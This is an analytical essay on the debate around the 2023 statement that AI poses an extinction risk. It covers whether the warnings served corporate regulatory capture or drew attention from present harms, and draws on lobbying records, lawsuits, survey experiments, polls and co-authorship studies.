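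CAIS's funding supports part of the account. In *2023*, Techdirt's review of the year, Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, and that more than 90% of CAIS's funds came from Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist grant-maker of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This largely answers Kantrowitz's question about who had paid, and it was not the AI companies. However, Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the funder and the companies are not wholly separate.

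The TESCREAL label fits the organisers and their funders better than the signers. Hinton came to his fears late, through his own work on neural networks, and neither Bill McKibben nor Bruce Schneier belongs to any of the seven movements. The label also covers both people who want to shut AI development down and people who want to speed it up, so it cannot be used to predict which side of the argument someone will take.

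### The quarrel of October 2023

Five months after the statement, some of the best-known scientists in the field made the same charge. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they wanted to get rid of open-source rivals (Business Insider, *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight*, 2023). He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. VentureBeat reported that he accused the companies of "lying".

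Ng did not say which companies he meant, but LeCun named the company leaders Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. In a reply to Max Tegmark on 29 October, he wrote that they were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were trying to capture the regulation of AI. He said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. LeCun warned that if the effort succeeded, a few companies would control AI, and with it everything people read and watch.

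Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, and that it was better to start talking about superintelligent AI early. An executive who was seeking regulatory capture would have said much the same, so his denial is weak evidence against the charge.

On 31 October Hinton wrote that Ng was calling the risk of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and that his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely was "a datapoint that does not fit". His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is much weaker evidence about Google, and Ng's accusation was against the companies. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were helping the companies "inadvertently".

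The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this sort "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because the laws closed their competitors for the day. The Baptists' sincerity was useful to the bootleggers. In the same way, sincere warnings about AI could help companies that stood to gain from regulation, so Hinton's reply does not refute LeCun's claim about regulatory capture.

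LeCun was less sure that the leaders were insincere. He joked that at least one big technology company, meaning Meta, was "not lying about AI existential risk". Then he wrote that "lying" was a big word, that he had not used it, and that he thought some of the leaders were genuinely worried. He considered them wrong, and arrogant enough to think that they could be trusted with AI but the public could not.

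Meta had an interest in this quarrel too. None of its leaders had signed the statement, and by October it was giving away its Llama models. Rules against releasing powerful models would have hurt it more than competitors who kept theirs closed, so it stood to gain if lawmakers thought the danger was imaginary. Ng also had an interest, since he runs a fund that starts AI companies. These interests are a poor reason to dismiss LeCun or Ng. In 2019, years before Llama, LeCun was already arguing that AI would have no drive to dominate people. But anyone who discounts Altman's fears because of OpenAI's business should discount LeCun's confidence just as much.

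### What the companies asked lawmakers for

A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than anything posted on Twitter. A company seeking protection from small competitors should lobby for costly rules with few exemptions. One that feels trapped in a race should lobby for binding rules on the largest developers, including itself. A company that mostly dislikes being regulated will oppose both.

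In the European Union, OpenAI mostly behaved like the last of these. On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement, Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. The Decoder (2023) reported that Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said lawmakers would not let Altman blackmail them. On 26 May, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* called this a U-turn.

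OpenAI had been quietly lobbying EU officials on the AI Act since 2022, as Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME from documents obtained through freedom of information requests. In a seven-page paper in September 2022, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a category that carried strict duties on transparency and human oversight. It opposed an amendment that would have classed models as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. Parliament's version of the act, in June 2023, left out the amendment and gave makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI answered that policymakers had requested the paper and that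 it supported the EU's goals.

Google and Microsoft wanted the heaviest duties to fall on the often smaller companies that apply AI to risky uses, rather than on those that build the general models. This is regulatory capture in the broad sense, and it pushes costs onto smaller firms, but the large companies did it by asking for lighter rules on themselves, not the heavier ones most critics on Twitter had expected them to request.

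None of this proves that Altman's fears were false. OpenAI's paper dealt with GPT-3, which nobody thought could cause human extinction, and a person can consistently want strict rules for future systems and light ones for present systems. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

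California's SB 1047 was a more direct test, because CAIS's political arm co-sponsored it. The 2024 bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Hinton and Bengio supported it. Ng and LeCun opposed it, as did OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

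A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead, and Meta did not endorse the bill. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, lobbied against it.

Both bills exempted small developers, so this record fits poorly with the capture claim. The bills' rules on catastrophic risk applied to the companies whose leaders had signed the statement, and OpenAI and Google resisted those rules. They look like ordinary companies avoiding regulation. That does count against their leaders' sincerity, because people trapped in a race should have welcomed a law that bound their rivals, although they might have thought a state law was the wrong tool. Anthropic's conduct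 fits better with the reply that the companies were trapped in a race, but supporting SB 53 committed it to fairly little change, since it already published much of what the law requires.

By 2026, critics were complaining about the contrast between AI companies' warnings and their lobbying. After OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other companies published an open letter about the dangers of AI, Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reported the response of the consumer group Public Citizen. Public Citizen quoted J.B. Branch, who directs its work on federal AI policy, as saying that companies could not "fight tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then "cry for help".

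### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs treat the executives' statements as sincere and add that "Defendants are not wrong."

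The paragraphs collecting the executives' warnings quote Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and even Mark Zuckerberg on the need to keep control of superintelligence. They do not cite the May 2023 statement. The quotations are more useful to a lawyer than the statement, which mentions no company and gives no probability.

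The plaintiffs also quote Anthropic's filing for its sale of shares, which warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This warning would be an odd way to advertise the company, but it is not quite an admission that the danger is real, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Another lawsuit is relevant to the reply that companies in a race can't safely stop alone. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (September 2026) reported an antitrust case accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at their paying subscribers' expense. If the reply is right, companies need an agreement to stop, but competition law may forbid them to make one without a government's help.

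OpenAI has since said it paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Merchant, Chowdhury and Sinofsky had said a sincere company would do this. But OpenAI paused after Florida had asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, so fear of a court order may explain the pause just as well as fear of AI does.

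## The charge that it drew attention from present harms

AI ethics researchers study the harms of AI already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Many of them responded to the statement by arguing that talk of extinction takes attention and effort away from those harms. Some added that the companies intended this. The distraction argument doesn't depend on intent, because a frightening story about the future could push duller problems off the agenda even if every signer was sincere.

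### The critics and their lists

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted on 30 May that when "the AI bros scream 'Look a monster!'" people should pull off the mask, Goudarzi reported. The image comes from the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, in which the monster usually turns out to be a crook in a mask. She said it hid data theft, wasteful use of energy, bias on a larger scale and a polluted information ecosystem. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, she also listed exploitative work, surveillance at borders and the theft of creative work.

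Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate research at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that companies like OpenAI were steering the public away from the question of whether people had consented to having their data used to train models. She also tweeted charts showing that Google's emissions from electricity more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, and wondered whether large language models such as Google's Bard had contributed. Bard came out in 2023, so it can't have caused that rise, though Google was already using other language models.

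In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said that such talk distracted the public and regulators. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal and chief adviser to the AI Now Institute, mocked the signers as technology leaders overpromising their product. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on problems they already knew about, such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy.

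Deborah Raji, a computer scientist and fellow at Mozilla, asked on Twitter why anything had to be an "existential risk" before it mattered. She was puzzled that people needed a story about saving the world when they could "just help the next person". Her complaint is about what deserves concern, which data can't settle. If only extinction risks count, wrongful arrests caused by faulty face matches would never qualify, however many there were.

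### An argument from March

Bender and three colleagues had published much of this argument two months earlier, in their reply to the pause letter. That letter cited their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticised the rush to build ever larger language models. The parrot in the title is a model that strings words together by probability, without reference to their meaning.

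Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell did not welcome the citation. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. Mitchell told Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Bender wrote on Twitter that the harms had never been about "too powerful" AI, Fortune (2023) reported.

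DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* mainly argued that the blame for harms lies with "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It asked regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. If a company causes the harm, the obvious remedy is to regulate it, whereas a company can present itself as an expert adviser when the danger is a machine that escapes everyone's control.

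DAIR posted the reply again on 30 May. It fitted the statement even better than the letter, because the letter had at least proposed watermarks and the statement named no harm except extinction.

### "Yes/and"

Dan Hendrycks used "yes/and" to mean that societies can manage several risks at once. He thought it reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. He told PBS that society could deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms" of AI products while it started to address potential ones. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), published in TIME that August, defended talking about both kinds of harm.

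Within about a week, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* backed three measures: legal liability for developers, scrutiny of general-purpose models from the training data onward, and human oversight of automated systems. The first two came from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker advises, and the third from the European Union's draft AI Act. The center pointed out in its newsletter that liability could cover anything from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons.

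The one-page endorsement makes it hard to accuse the Center of wanting to bury present harms. But it required little of the Center, and the publicity could still have drawn attention from those harms, whatever the Center intended. Hendrycks said that societies can deal with several risks at once, but the critics doubted that they would.

Alarm about extinction can reduce or increase the attention paid to present harms, depending on how much new attention it brings to AI and how much of the total goes to extinction. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten hours a year on AI, all on present harms. If an alarming statement raises the total to sixteen hours and eight go to extinction, eight are left for present harms, two fewer than before. If the total rises to twenty hours and eight go to extinction, twelve are left, two more than before.

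In a Noema essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors named regulators, the public and other AI researchers as people who might be distracted. Editors and funders could be too. The best evidence is about the public.

### What headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

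Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a catastrophic danger, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would sound alike. In the first study, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be if they happened. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

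The catastrophe headlines had an effect. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If extinction stories distract readers, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. They mostly did not:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
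|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is needed because testing 69 hypotheses will produce some false positives by chance. Only the first result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is evidence against the distraction argument.

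The drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact fits poorly with the paper's title. It is the largest effect in the table, it is what the critics would predict, and it only narrowly misses the threshold. However, the third study measured perceived impact again in a larger sample and found a slight rise. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they have no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

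The critics meant attention that is limited, such as space on a newspaper's front page, but these ratings let a participant give both dangers a ten. The first two studies also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings. They also measured the effect of five headlines in one sitting, while the public had months of such coverage in 2023. Their participants were ordinary members of the public, and a lawmaker with one bill to sponsor or an editor with one reporter to assign might react quite differently.

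### Lawmakers, searches and grants

The evidence for everyone else is rougher. Swoboda and colleagues draw on an analysis that an AI governance researcher posted on an effective altruism forum in late 2023. The researcher admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, and called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

The evidence on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the main American measure on AI after the statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had criticised the talk of extinction, welcomed it as comprehensive. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The researcher reasonably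 thought an international summit would naturally take up global dangers, but a critic could fairly count the summit as an example of what she had predicted.

Google searches for ethics advocates and their organisations mostly held steady or rose after the spring of 2023. The researcher also built a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally, but most of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while those for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The researcher had limited confidence in the model because other events could have affected both kinds of search, and people look up copyright for many reasons besides AI.

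On Twitter, ethics advocates gained followers faster during and after that spring, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Bender and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Disputing a famous statement may have helped them get noticed. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two, both more per year than in 2021. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But grants take months to arrange, so a change in funders' priorities might not have shown up yet.

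All these figures are hard to interpret because ChatGPT was making people curious about everything to do with AI. Interest in bias rose, but it might have risen even faster without the warnings.

There is less evidence about press coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines for the view that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. But Vice, Popular Science and PBS all included the distraction complaint in their reports on the statement, so people who came to read about extinction also read about present harms. Three outlets are too few to show how common such coverage was.

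Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, also examined the argument's logic. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. They reconstruct the argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on policy.
- It leads companies to frame public discussion around the future.
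- It leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

According to the argument, people neglect present harms if these things happen. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have also dominated debates over tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers. Governor Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, cleaning biased data out of a training set might do nothing to prevent extinction.

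Their reconstruction makes the argument easier to refute than it needs to be. If attention is limited, discussion of extinction can crowd out discussion of bias without hype or scheming executives. The Newsom example is also out of date, because in 2025 he signed a milder law on catastrophic risk. They do show that the critics asserted a cause and an effect and offered very little evidence for either.

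### What the public thought of the sentence

Nobody knows how opinion on Twitter divided, but on 2 and 3 June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, showed the statement to 2,407 American adults online. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

Despite agreement with the statement, about 68% of respondents worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all, almost the same share as in April. Half put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 15% or less, and the most common answer was around 1%. Rethink Priorities warned that people who agree with the statement may still oppose particular policies.

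For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 new people whether they agreed with the statement and sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed. Of those who disagreed, about 36% said other problems mattered more, 23.4% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet. An answer could fit more than one category. The sample was small and unweighted, and people are not always good at explaining their own opinions.

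People who put other problems first named nuclear war, pandemics and above all climate change. A few mentioned AI ethics or governments using AI against their own citizens, but AI's present harms were not a separate category. This differs from the distraction argument, because extinction risk was competing, if at all, mostly with dangers outside AI. Younger people raised other priorities more often (43.3% of the younger half, against 27.8% of the older half).

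Later polls used the same sentence and got very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the most recent poll and also gives the figures for two others.

| Who ran the poll | Who answered | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | 59% |
| YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | 70% |
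| Harvard Undergraduate Association, 2024 | 273 Harvard undergraduates | about 40% |
| Kestin and Soares, March 2026 | 89 people at a talk at Harvard | 93% before, 96% after |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for tighter regulation of AI. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of extinction for years. The talk was about his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the people who came to hear it were not typical, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The four results depend so heavily on who was in the room that they can't show whether agreement has risen since 2023.

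### Two camps of researchers?

Much of the quarrel on Twitter assumed that researchers belong to one of two camps, safety or ethics, which compete for the same money and attention. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) dispute this in *Views on AI aren't binary*, first posted in December 2023. They describe a stereotype in which ethics researchers care about bias and inequality, think the problem is social and dismiss recent progress as hype, while safety researchers care about extinction, think the problem is technical and believe the hype. They argue that real people mix these views, and that others, such as open-source developers and security specialists, fit neither description.

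They also find that the two supposed camps agree on a good deal. Both blame competition between companies, doubt that companies take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same rules. The Center for AI Safety, for example, endorsed the AI Now Institute's proposals. The camps differ most over how likely AI is to escape human control. The researcher who studied searches and grants reached a similar view, and concluded that the argument about distraction was itself distracting people from the size of the risks.

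Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, about 45% used only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. Safety research had evidently not displaced ethics research at these conferences, although two of the twelve specialise in ethics.

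Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The camps are of similar size, so the figure would be about 50% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to camp. This is strong evidence of a divide, but it probably leaves out a lot of people. Roytburg and Miller counted 51% of these authors as "mixed", meaning their papers had keywords of both kinds. The figures they give for each camp, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, yield exactly 83.1% if one ignores collaborations with mixed authors. The 83.1% therefore seems to cover only the authors who were not mixed, about half of the total. But a single stray keyword could make an author mixed, so that group may include many people who have little to do with the other camp.

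Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors appear in 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration isn't due to the division between the camps. Co-authorship also misses some connections, since people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. And because the study pooled six years of papers, its figures don't show whether the two groups worked together less after May 2023.
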